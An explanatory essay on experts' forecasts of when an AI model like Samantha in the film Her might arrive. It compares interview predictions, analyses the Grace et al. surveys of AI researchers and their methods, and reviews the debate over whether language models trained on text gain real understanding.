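In the 2019 *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked LeCun whether his earlier description of *Her* as "way out of reach" was out of date. "It's still way out of reach," LeCun replied. He compared the work ahead to a mountain range. Researchers could see the first mountain, learning how the world works by observation, but didn't know whether there were fifty more behind it. He thought earlier researchers had been too optimistic because they, too, had seen only the first peak.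 This time he named no date, which was more consistent with his argument that researchers didn't know how much work remained.

LeCun and Kurzweil agree that an assistant like Samantha in *Her* requires human-level AI, but they disagree about when it will arrive. In slides for a March 2024 talk, LeCun (2024) used *Her* to illustrate a future assistant, wrote that such assistants need human-level intelligence, and added that "we are nowhere near human-level AI today". Both forecasts could fail if Norvig is right that a good enough assistant needs less than human-level intelligence.

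Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, answered a narrower question in March 2016, just after his Go-playing program AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol. He had shown a slide from the film *Her* in a presentation, and in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, Byford asked him for The Verge whether Samantha, the film's AI, was the endgame. Hassabis said no, and explained that the film was just an easy, popular way to picture what he meant, a phone assistant that understood context and what its user was trying to do.

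Byford then asked when people would notice a difference on their phones. Hassabis expected subtle improvements in two to three years, so between March 2018 and March 2019. A "big step change" was "maybe" four, five or "five-plus" years away, so March 2020 at the earliest, with no latest date. He reasoned that assistants failed as soon as a user strayed from the requests engineers had programmed them to handle, and that software that learned from the ground up would be more flexible. He called assistants "very core" to the future of Google, which owned his company.

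The two forecasts in *iTnews* are the boldest. James Canton, a futurist, thought "ubiquitous general conversational AI" would arrive in two to five years or sooner, so by 2022. *iTnews* gives no reason for this. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, expected people to be conversing with machines "as if they're intelligent" within ten years, so by 2027. He pointed to the growing amount of conversation that chatbots could learn from, which Cleverbot was collecting. His forecast is much easier to meet than Canton's because "as if" makes it about how people treat the machine. Carpenter also expected people to argue about this, saying that they keep changing what they count as intelligent as they get used to what machines can do.

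In the same article, Tuttle discussed something much more modest than Samantha. He described "truly conversational AI" as a way to order from a restaurant, book a flight or arrange a doctor's appointment. Anyone who compared this with his 2014 answer without noting which technology each referred to would think he had changed his mind about *Her*.

Boris Katz of MIT, whose work on answering questions in plain English helped lead to Siri and Alexa, had the least faith in the technology of the time. Knight (2019) interviewed him that March for *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed*. Katz felt proud of the assistants but also almost embarrassed, because they were "so incredibly stupid". He said machine learning was very good at finding regularities in language, and because people keep saying the same things, a program could use those regularities to seem intelligent,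 but it would not achieve "real understanding". He gave the example of a book that won't fit in a red box "because it is too small". A person knows at once that "it" means the box, because they know how objects fit together.

His forecast is about a method and has no date. It would be right if machines needed more than extra data and better statistics to reach real understanding, such as a baby's experience of seeing and touching, and wrong if they didn't. Someone would have to define "real understanding" before the forecast could be settled. His research taught language to machines in simulated physical worlds, which gave him a stake in the forecast being right.

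### The due dates

None of these people gave a probability. The last column follows the conventions above, with dates counted from the interview.

| Speaker and date | Object | Timing as reported | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and Phoenix, January 2014 | A personable assistant like Samantha | Not within 30 years; also "a couple of decades" | NET 2044 or about 2034 |
| Kurzweil, February 2014 | Insulting game character, freckle-sized cameras | Around 2020, give or take a couple of years | 2018 to 2022 |
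| Kurzweil, February 2014 | Samantha | "at 2029" | 2029 |
| Fenn, February 2014 | A computer that knows its user better than any human does | "not as far off as you may think" | None |
| Hinton, May 2015 | Common sense | Within a decade | BY May 2025 |
| Hinton, May 2015 | Computers as friends | "not long afterwards" | None |
| LeCun, 2015 | Something like *Her* | "decades away" | NET 2035 |
| Hassabis, March 2016 | Subtly better phone assistants | Two to three years | March 2018 to March 2019 |
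| Hassabis, March 2016 | A big step change in phone assistants | Four to five, or "five-plus", years | From March 2020, no deadline |
| Canton, about March 2017 | General conversational AI everywhere | Two to five years, or sooner | BY 2022 |
| Carpenter, about March 2017 | Conversing with machines as if they were intelligent | Within 10 years | BY 2027 |
| Katz, March 2019 | Real understanding | Not with current techniques | None |
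| LeCun, 2019 | *Her* | "still way out of reach" | None |

Sorting the table by date would be misleading, because nearly every row is about a different achievement. Canton's 2022 date was for conversation and Kurzweil's 2029 date was for a machine equal to a person, so the seven-year gap doesn't mean they disagreed.

The rows are also a poor sample of expert opinion. Most of the speakers worked for companies that were building assistants or the AI behind them, and reporters chose them because they were prominent or likely to say something interesting. Reporters would probably have left out a researcher who replied "I don't know".

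### How retelling changes a forecast

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast shows how quickly a prediction's wording can change when others report it. He wrote that he would place Samantha "at" 2029. The Verge's headline said he thought *Her* "will be a reality by 2029", which turned an estimate into a deadline and dropped his qualifier "reasonably believable". Two days later, *Computer dating* (Child, 2014) reported in the Guardian that the "AI dating" in the film might be possible by 2029. Child's version could come true years before Kurzweil's does, because people can date a chatbot, in some sense, long before any chatbot is as capable as a human.

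Some retellings were faithful. The blog post *Kurzweil reviews Her*, on kottke.org, quoted the relevant paragraphs, including both dates and the margin for error.

The Guardian reporter who interviewed Hinton wrote, without quoting him, that Google was on the brink of developing algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. The next day, Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015) put the reporter's words in quotation marks and attributed them to Hinton. Anyone who found only the second article would see a confident, direct quotation from a famous scientist who may never have said it.

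Android Authority's *Google's DeepMind AI wants to make your smartphone virtual assistant better* (2016) changed what Hassabis had forecast. Byford had asked him when phone assistants would improve, and he said two to three years. The article gave that as the time until users felt the benefits of "AlphaGo-style learning". If assistants had improved by some other method in 2018, the original forecast would have been right and the article's version wrong.

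In *An OS You'll Love?*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot, theodp wrote that Stephen Wolfram thought an operating system like Samantha "isn't that far off". Wolfram sounded less hopeful in the remarks Dice quoted from the same Wall Street Journal piece. He said he used to believe in a general-purpose AI with superhuman versions of human attributes, but that this was "really not the pattern that we're seeing". He may also have said something more hopeful to the Journal, but judging by the quoted words alone, he expected powerful AI that didn't much resemble a person.

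A headline can mislead even when the interview below it is careful. The title of Knight's piece includes the word "doomed", but Katz doesn't use it in his answers. The full title also includes "without a new AI approach", and leaving that out turns a conditional criticism into a prediction of failure.

Memorable answers also get repeated more than careful ones. "Decades away" is easier to quote than LeCun's admission, in the same email interview, that nobody knew the obstacles. People with striking views also get asked again. In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* included Kurzweil among its six voices on the future of AI. A reader who collects forecasts by searching the news will therefore find too many from such people, and will often find the same statement repeated. Ten articles repeating the same 2029 forecast should count as one forecast. The best protection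 is to find the earliest version and copy the sentence that contains the date, along with the question the person was answering.

### What they have said since 2025

In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that Kurzweil still stood by his decades-old forecast for around 2029 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). We can't tell from the date alone whether events have gone about as he expected or whether he would keep the date whatever happened. Knowing what he expected to see by 2020 or 2025 would help, which is one reason to keep his smaller forecasts as well as the famous one.

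LeCun's estimate seems to have shortened considerably. Around the turn of 2025, when some people thought OpenAI's new o3 model might already count as artificial general intelligence, The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reported that he thought it was several years away, not decades. But Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns*, also from his time at Meta, reported that he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade.

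Most of this change comes from the passing of time. "Decades" in 2015 meant 2035 at the earliest. Ten years later, someone with the same opinion would say "at least a decade", the phrase Digital Watch reported. If "several years" means the early 2030s, the forecast did move earlier, but only by a few years. The comparison is fair because LeCun equated a *Her*-like assistant with human-level AI in his 2024 slides.

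LeCun has not changed his mind about the method. In a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). But in a discussion of the past decade's progress, he conceded that he hadn't expected such a simple form of prediction to work so well for text (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). He had spent years on prediction from video, which turned out to be much harder.

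His opinion has changed less than his incentives. In 2015 he played down *Her* while working for a company that was launching an assistant. He now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs and says he is devoting all his efforts to an alternative to language models, so he gains if people share his doubts. He had those doubts before he stood to gain from them, which is a reason not to dismiss them, but a new statement from him is weaker independent evidence than his 2015 one.

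Hassabis's complaints about AI assistants have changed since 2016, when he objected that engineers had programmed their responses in advance and wanted an assistant that could cope with a request nobody had planned for. By January 2025, when he spoke to Kantrowitz (2025), he was planning to put Google's assistants into smart glasses, and he didn't expect any laboratory to reach human-level AI that year. In a later interview with Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, he said that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet" and that it also needed better memory. He was now asking for improvements to a system that could already talk about almost anything.

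## Reading surveys of AI researchers

A survey can put the same question to a whole field, not just to the people a reporter chooses to interview. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely than others to reply. Of the researchers invited, 352 responded, or about one in five.

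Respondents were somewhat more junior than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1. This probably matters little, because seniority did not predict respondents' forecasts. Where they had studied mattered far more. The survey's most ambitious milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. A headline about what "AI researchers" expect therefore depends partly on how many people from each group were in the sample.

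The questionnaire took about 12 minutes. To keep it that short, Grace and colleagues showed most questions to a random subset of respondents. They asked about 32 narrower milestones, and as few as 24 people answered some of them.

### From three answers to a date

For each milestone, some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of achieving it to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For a machine that handles telephone banking, the median answers were 3, 6 and 10 years, according to Levermore (2023), who later graded the milestones in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Suppose one respondent gave those numbers.

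The researchers then fitted a gamma curve to the three points. Two numbers define such a curve. The shape, k, sets how sharply the probability is concentrated, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve along the calendar. The probability density t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). If F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by year t, a computer adjusts k and θ until this sum is as small as possible:

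(F(3) − 0.10)² + (F(6) − 0.50)² + (F(10) − 0.90)²

The best fit for our respondent has a shape of about 5 and a scale of about 1.27 years. The fitted curve gives 9%, 51% and 89% at the three dates, each about a percentage point away from the respondent's answer. It also gives probabilities for dates the respondent gave no answer for, such as a 75% chance by year eight.

Grace and colleagues then averaged the respondents' curves, which can produce a date that no respondent believes in. Suppose a second respondent sees almost no chance of automated phone banking within 15 years and a 50% chance within 30. At year 10, the first respondent's curve is at 89% and the second's is near zero, so the average is about 45%. The average reaches 50% at around year 15, although the first respondent is almost certain that automated phone banking will exist by then and the second is almost certain that it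 won't.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, combined answers differently. They took the median shape and the median scale across all respondents and drew a single curve from them. This method is less sensitive to extreme answers, and it produces a steeper curve, so the group looks more certain. For HLMI, the choice of method made little difference, since the 2016 answers give an even-odds date of 2061 when averaged and 2058 by the median method. The difference may be larger for other questions. The 2016 paper put even odds of an AI-written bestseller at 2049, but Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the 2016 figure, probably because they recalculated it.

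Both methods also assume that every milestone will happen eventually, because a gamma curve always rises to 100%. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey recorded "never" as 100 million years. There are many such choices, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) is a full report on them.

### The milestones nearest to an assistant

Seven of the 32 milestones resemble tasks a conversational assistant does. The last column gives the number of years from 2016 until the averaged curve reached 50%, and the corresponding calendar year.

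| Milestone | What the machine had to do | People asked | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer anything easily googled better than an expert with internet access | 46 | 7.2 years (2023) |
| Transcription | Write down speech in varied accents and a noisy place as well as a typical person | 33 | 7.8 years (2024) |
| Translation | Match a fluent but untrained bilingual person, for most kinds of text and most popular languages | 42 | 8 years (2024) |
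| Phone banking | Match human operators | 31 | 8.2 years (2024) |
| Reading aloud | Make a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's | 43 | 9 years (2025) |
| Open-ended factual questions | Beat an expert with internet access on questions such as why the lights dim when the microwave is on | 38 | 9.8 years (2026) |
| Questions with no settled answer | Answer well on matters such as whether it is safe to see a chiropractor | 47 | 10 years (2026) |

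Phone banking is the task closest to a whole assistant, because an operator has to listen, take turns, understand an unexpected request and act on it. Under the full description, the AI must serve customers at least as well as a human operator would and be no more annoying to deal with. It also has to cope with "many one-off tasks", for example when a customer needs a replacement card or can't work out part of the bank's website.

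This is a better resolution criterion than most interviews provide because it includes a comparison with humans and excludes systems that can handle only the most common requests. The clause about annoyance is also good. But the description leaves unclear what share of calls the machine must handle, whether a person may step in, and who decides how annoyed the customers are. As with the other milestones, respondents were estimating when such a system would be feasible, which could be before any bank installed one.

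Some of the other standards are stricter than an assistant needs to meet. It can be useful without a voice that would fool an expert listener, and most human secretaries could not answer questions better than a specialist with a search engine. Transcription is a fairer test, because an assistant must hear as well as a person does.

Phone banking also has two dates for a 50% chance, and both are correct. Among people who were asked for a number of years, the median answer was six, which points to 2022. The averaged curve also includes people who answered a differently worded question, and it reaches 50% in 2024. If the 31 respondents were split about equally between the two wordings, only about 15 people produced the 3-, 6- and 10-year figures, and replacing a few of them could have changed those figures by a year or two.

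### How wording moves the dates

The survey's second wording, which fixed the years and asked for probabilities, consistently produced later dates than the first. For HLMI, respondents to the first wording typically gave a 50% chance within 40 years. Those whom the researchers asked directly about 40 years typically said 30%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account of the results from the research group behind the survey. (The 2016 paper describes the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but Zhang and colleagues, who reused the HLMI question, give them as 10, 20 and 40.)

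Wording affected the nearer milestones as well. Grace (2017) wrote that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 milestones were more likely than not to be reached within ten years, depending on the wording. The averaged curves gave 20. A journalist could have accurately reported either that researchers expected half of these abilities within a decade or that they expected nearly all of them.

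The effect has persisted. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that people who were given probabilities expected a 57% shorter wait for human-level AI than the other respondents did. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 17 years under one wording and within 34 years under the other. The published date of 2047 combines the answers of these two groups, which were about 2040 and about 2057.

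Neither wording is known to be more accurate, so the researchers reasonably weight them equally. But the resulting single date doesn't show the gap between the two wordings, which is a form of uncertainty. The gap also matters when comparing a survey with an interview. "When do you expect it?" resembles the first wording, and "Will we have it in ten years?" resembles the second, so the same expert might sound more optimistic to one reporter than to another.

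Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the forecasts much more. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", which they defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the averaged forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 50% chance of full automation within about 122 years. They gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and of full automation within 20.

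The two questions differed in other ways. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. In the later surveys, they also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may remind people of difficulties that "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

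It isn't clear which of these explanations is right, and the gap has appeared in every round in which the researchers asked both questions. This suggests some caution about concluding that an assistant can do a secretary's job because it can do the things a secretary does. Experts may give much later dates for the job even when they can't say what more it requires.

### The same questions in 2019, 2022 and 2023

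Repeating a survey shows whether opinion is changing if the questions and respondents stay similar. In the later rounds, they stayed similar to varying degrees.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 | 524, of which 296 had usable forecasts | 20% | 2060, with an easier definition |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

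In the 2019 round, Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so an unchanged date would suggest that researchers had, if anything, become slightly more cautious.

They also contacted the 352 people from 2016 again, which better tests whether individuals had changed their minds. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 to their earlier answers. This group's even-odds date for HLMI, under the original definition, moved from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, the shift could easily be due to chance.

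Forecasts for the nearer milestones moved the other way. The 2019 respondents gave even odds that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, about 25 years earlier than the recalculated date from the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect new language models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Respondents apparently noticed that machines were getting better at writing but didn't conclude that they were closer to doing everything.

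The 2022 survey is easier to compare with 2016 because respondents came from the same two conferences and, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all the questions were identical. The HLMI date had moved by only a year in six years. The main source for this round and the next is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version, October 2025). It reports that 15 of the 18 milestones it compared with 2016 had moved later. The 18 seem to be the ones in the 2016 paper's chart, which include phone banking, transcription, translation and reading aloud.

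In the October 2023 survey, conducted after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The researchers had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave answers similar to those of the other respondents, so the new sample doesn't explain the change. Forecasts for the 32 milestones moved much less, by an average of one year. Of these, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later.

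The table shows how much estimates for the seven milestones closest to an assistant fell between 2022 and 2023. Each estimate is the average number of years until respondents thought the milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The table includes only respondents who were asked for a number of years, and the averages leave out the highest and lowest answers.

| Milestone | Fall in the even-odds answer | Confidence interval |
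|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 1.2 years | −0.7 to 3.1 |
| Factual questions | 1.6 years | −1.1 to 4.3 |
| Reading aloud | 1.9 years | −0.2 to 4.0 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2.3 years | 0.2 to 4.3 |
| Translation | 2.7 years | −2.3 to 7.6 |
| Transcription | 2.7 years | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 5.0 years | 1.1 to 8.9 |

All seven forecasts fell, but only three fell by enough to rule out chance with any confidence. The forecast for questions with no settled answer fell most, which is what one would expect from people who had spent a year asking a chatbot all kinds of questions. The forecast for phone banking fell least, which also makes some sense, because ChatGPT showed that a machine could talk, but an operator also has to get the replacement card sent out.

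Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods said the results would come soon. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026), still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. That survey is now three years old, and its respondents had never used most of the assistants now on sale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a newer panel, which is asked different questions.

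### Did respondents give future dates for things AI could already do?

Critics of the 2022 survey say respondents predicted that some milestones were years away when machines had already reached them. If so, the respondents misjudged what machines could already do, and their forecasts deserve less trust.

A future date alone doesn't prove the charge, because the method can only produce future dates. The question began "How many years until", which suggests that the milestone hasn't been reached, and a gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey. Even if every respondent thought AI had reached a milestone years earlier, the fitted date would fall slightly after the survey. The researchers also kept every milestone from 2016, including any they thought AI had already achieved, so that they could compare the rounds.

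Some of the 15 later dates were unavoidable, because the original dates had passed or were just passing by the time of the next survey. In the 2016 survey, AI had even odds of beating the best Angry Birds players by 2019, winning the World Series of Poker by early 2020, and folding laundry and beating the best StarCraft players by 2022.

It matters how far ahead the answers were, and the changes between 2022 and 2023 set a minimum for the 2022 answers, because nobody can expect a wait of less than zero. The average expected wait for AI to write simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list by quicksort, fell by 2.5 years, so it must have been at least 2.5 years in 2022. That means respondents in the summer of 2022 put even odds of this at the end of 2024 or later.

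By then, programmers had been using GitHub Copilot, which writes code from a description, for a year. GitHub opened it to all developers on 21 June 2022, while the survey was running. Quicksort appears in many textbooks, and Copilot could write it. The charge looks right here, though a defender could point out that under the milestone, the machine would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted.

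The predicted wait for poker fell by one year, so it must have been at least a year in 2022. Yet the program Pluribus had already beaten leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. A tournament with thousands of entrants is different, but "feasible" only meant that a top lab could build the system within a year, and it is hard to believe that no top lab could have done so in 2022.

The case is weaker for the milestones most relevant to a conversational assistant. In mid-2022, no machine could match a bank's telephone staff on unusual requests. Transcription is a borderline case. The 2022 forecast was at least 2.7 years, but OpenAI released its speech recognizer Whisper that September, seven weeks after the survey closed, and described it as approaching human accuracy in English. Whether Whisper met the standard depends on how much noise and how many accents one expects it to handle.

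Several points may count in the respondents' favor. Some milestone descriptions are so demanding that even an impressive product can fall short of them. An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a group answers "zero" and the other half answers "five years", the average is two and a half years, even though half the group knew that the machine already existed. The researchers who ran the survey also assigned milestones at random, so an expert on computer vision might have had to estimate a date for a poker milestone.

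The last reply is fair to the individual researchers but doesn't help the survey much, because if they don't follow progress outside their own area, some of the survey's answers come from people who don't know. Haste probably made some answers worse too. AI Impacts told people in 2022 that the questionnaire would take around 15 minutes. In 2023, the survey team had to discard 555 answers from 206 people who had said that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible.

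So the criticism applies to some milestones but not to the survey as a whole. When respondents predict that something is two or three years away, it may already exist. A three-year error about the present matters much less for a forecast of 2047, but a forecast that distant is subject to the wording effects instead.

### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys included a question about when a complete assistant would arrive. The milestones cover hearing, speaking and answering questions, and the phone banking milestone also includes some action on the customer's behalf. None of them requires a machine to remember a person for months or to notice that someone is upset. The 2023 survey came a little closer, with a question about what at least some advanced AI systems would be like in 2043. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report that 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely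 that such systems would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. But this result also concerns only conversation, and the question covered no other year.

We can't get the missing date by combining the forecasts for the separate abilities. Suppose each of the six abilities has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year. If they depend on the same breakthrough and always arrive together, the chance of having all six by then is 50%. If they are independent, it is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. The surveys don't show where the true chance lies between these figures, because no respondent had to say how one milestone affects another.

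The surveys allow a rough range of dates for a full assistant. It can't be feasible before its parts are, so the 2016 respondents should not have given it even odds before 2024, their date for transcription. HLMI would include everything a paid assistant does, so they should not have put the assistant later than 2061, their date for HLMI. The 2023 answers bring that later limit forward to 2047. Kurzweil's 2029 falls within the range. LeCun said "decades away" in 2015, so his forecast also fits if he meant two or three decades, or 2035 to 2045.

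## Telling narrow performance from general understanding

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton expected computers to have common sense within a decade, while Yann LeCun thought an assistant like Samantha was decades away. Both had worked for years on the same kind of neural network, for which they later shared a Turing Award, and they had seen much the same demonstrations. They disagreed partly about what a good demonstration shows. If a program must understand sentences to translate them well, broader understanding may be close. But if it translates well only by finding regularities in text, its success is little help in predicting when it will be able to plan a birthday dinner.

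### What we infer from a performance

Rodney Brooks has argued for years that people misjudge machines by treating them like other people. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he partly blamed words such as "think" and "intelligence". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called these "suitcase words" because people pack so many meanings into them. People can apply such a word to a program that does one of the things it covers, then assume the program can do the others.

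Brooks gave his clearest example in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If someone tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. Brooks wrote that computers that could label such a photo had "no chance" of answering these questions. They produced labels and could not accept questions.

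We can infer general understanding from a single skill in people because their related abilities develop together. Anyone who can recognize a game of Frisbee has spent years around parks, babies and flying objects. A program that learned from labelled photos lacks that experience, so we have to check whether it has the related abilities.

Brooks repeated the argument in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that a person who can discuss a radiology image can surely look out of the window and describe the weather, but that the same isn't true of an AI system. He also complained that enthusiasts were sharing only brilliant answers and critics only stupid ones, while users could not tell in advance which kind they would get.

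A current assistant can look at the photo and answer all the Frisbee questions, so the example no longer shows a gap between people and machines. This doesn't count as a failed forecast, because Brooks was right about the labelling programs of 2017 and gave no date for their successors. His complaint about not knowing which answer you will get is more relevant to today's assistants.

### Is a first step progress towards the goal?

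A related mistake is to assume that a continuous path leads from today's programs to human-level intelligence, so that any improvement is progress along it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) discussed the fallacy and noted that people had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI.

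Mitchell gave a reason to doubt that the path from narrow performance to general understanding is continuous. Machines can get the right answers through "shortcut learning", picking up statistical associations that happen to work on the training data. The names of tests hide this problem. A program that beats people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation has beaten them on a set of limited exercises, but the word "understanding" can mislead headline writers into reporting more than that.

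Of her three examples, Deep Blue and Watson led to nothing like Samantha, but GPT-3 led to ChatGPT about two and a half years later. So the reasoning is fallacious, even though its conclusion can be true. One sensible test of a first step is whether the method can take on related tasks without engineers building them in. Deep Blue could not write a letter, whereas GPT-3's successors learned to explain jokes, write programs and plan holidays through much the same training.

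LeCun compared the steps ahead to mountains hidden behind the first peak, because even after a real first step we know little about how many remain. Mitchell left open whether more data and larger networks would be enough or something more fundamental was missing, but she expected the field's cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue. Five years later, no "AI winter" like those of the 1970s and late 1980s has arrived.

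### Can a program learn about the world from text?

LeCun says that language models lack a world model. In his conversation with James Manyika, he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. LeCun and Manyika also call it a causal model. Someone with a world model can imagine moving a table and foresee what will happen to the wine glasses on it before she moves it.

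Babies build such a model before they can speak. In his 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun cited a colleague's chart of when this happens. At two or three months, babies can tell animate from inanimate objects, and at about four months they can tell whether an object will fall. They learn that unsupported things drop at eight or nine months, which is why they throw toys from the high chair and watch them land.

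He also said that a machine could be stupid in three ways: it could have a wrong model of the world, have the wrong objective, or fail to find a plan even when its model and objective are right. An assistant with the first fault would book a 20-minute connection at an airport that takes an hour to cross. With the second, it would save its user ten dollars by choosing a flight at 4 a.m. With the third, it would have every constraint on the trip and still not find an itinerary.

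LeCun doubts that predicting words is enough, because words are unusually easy to predict. A language model can give a probability to every word in a fixed list, but video has too many possible frames to list. Even for a grey picture of 100 by 100 dots, with 256 possible shades for each dot, the number of possible versions has more than 24,000 digits. LeCun would instead have the machine predict a summary of what comes next, leaving out details such as the texture of the floor. According to Brown University, he thinks that learning a world model requires images, video, audio and other noisy data as well as text.

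Brooks agrees that machines need to understand the world, but he scorns the current enthusiasm for world models. He wrote in January 2026 that people use the term to mean whatever suits them. He thought it "wacky" to have a machine learn a world model by playing video games, since a game's code already contains one.

Hinton takes nearly the opposite view from LeCun. The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes his argument that, to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said". On this view, training produces understanding because nothing else would predict so well. He went further at the Ai4 conference, according to R&D World, saying that large language models are the best model we have of how people understand language. He built a small language model in 1985 as a theory of how people learn what words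 mean.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, gave a similar defence in a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered. He compared training to evolution, in which the simple rule of having more offspring produced very complicated creatures. Predicting the next word, he suggested, might also produce something complicated.

The statistician who wrote the 2023 post replied to Hinton that he spends much of his own time in research meetings doing "glorified autocomplete". If an expert can make useful remarks on autopilot, good prediction doesn't always require much thought at that moment. This weakens Hinton's "only way" claim but doesn't settle the matter, because the expert's automatic remarks draw on decades of understanding the subject.

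A program will complete the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, so she bought a larger…" with "suitcase" if it understands sizes, but also if it has learned only that people buy larger suitcases more often than larger trophies. The correct answer therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Deciding between them requires cases where they predict different answers.

### The object on the table

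LeCun gave such an example in a January 2022 interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would therefore never learn it.

A chatbot answered a close variant of the question the following year. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was told about a vase in the middle of a round table one metre across. ChatGPT calculated that the edge was 50 cm from the centre, so pushing the vase 51 cm in any direction would make it fall. It added that a glass vase falling a metre onto a paved floor would probably shatter. In this version somebody pushes the vase instead of the table, but chatbots have since answered LeCun's own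 question correctly too. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cited LeCun's claim as an example of a confident prediction that GPT-4 had overturned within about a year.

LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes the fact down. But people do write about trays, tablecloths, removal vans and dinners on ships, and a model can presumably combine what it learns from those accounts. That is some evidence for Hinton's side, because the model had to go beyond any single sentence it had read.

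*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a summary of a later conversation, contains a smaller claim that still stands. LeCun asks why models that pass the bar exam can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn in one attempt to clear a table and fill the dishwasher. He is asking how much experience a machine needs and whether it can act on what it knows, and a correct answer about a vase doesn't settle either question.

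### Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test intended to be impossible to pass using shortcuts. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), three of whom had helped to create or promote the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two:

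- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

The reader has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Boris Katz's example of a book that won't fit in a red box is the same kind of puzzle.

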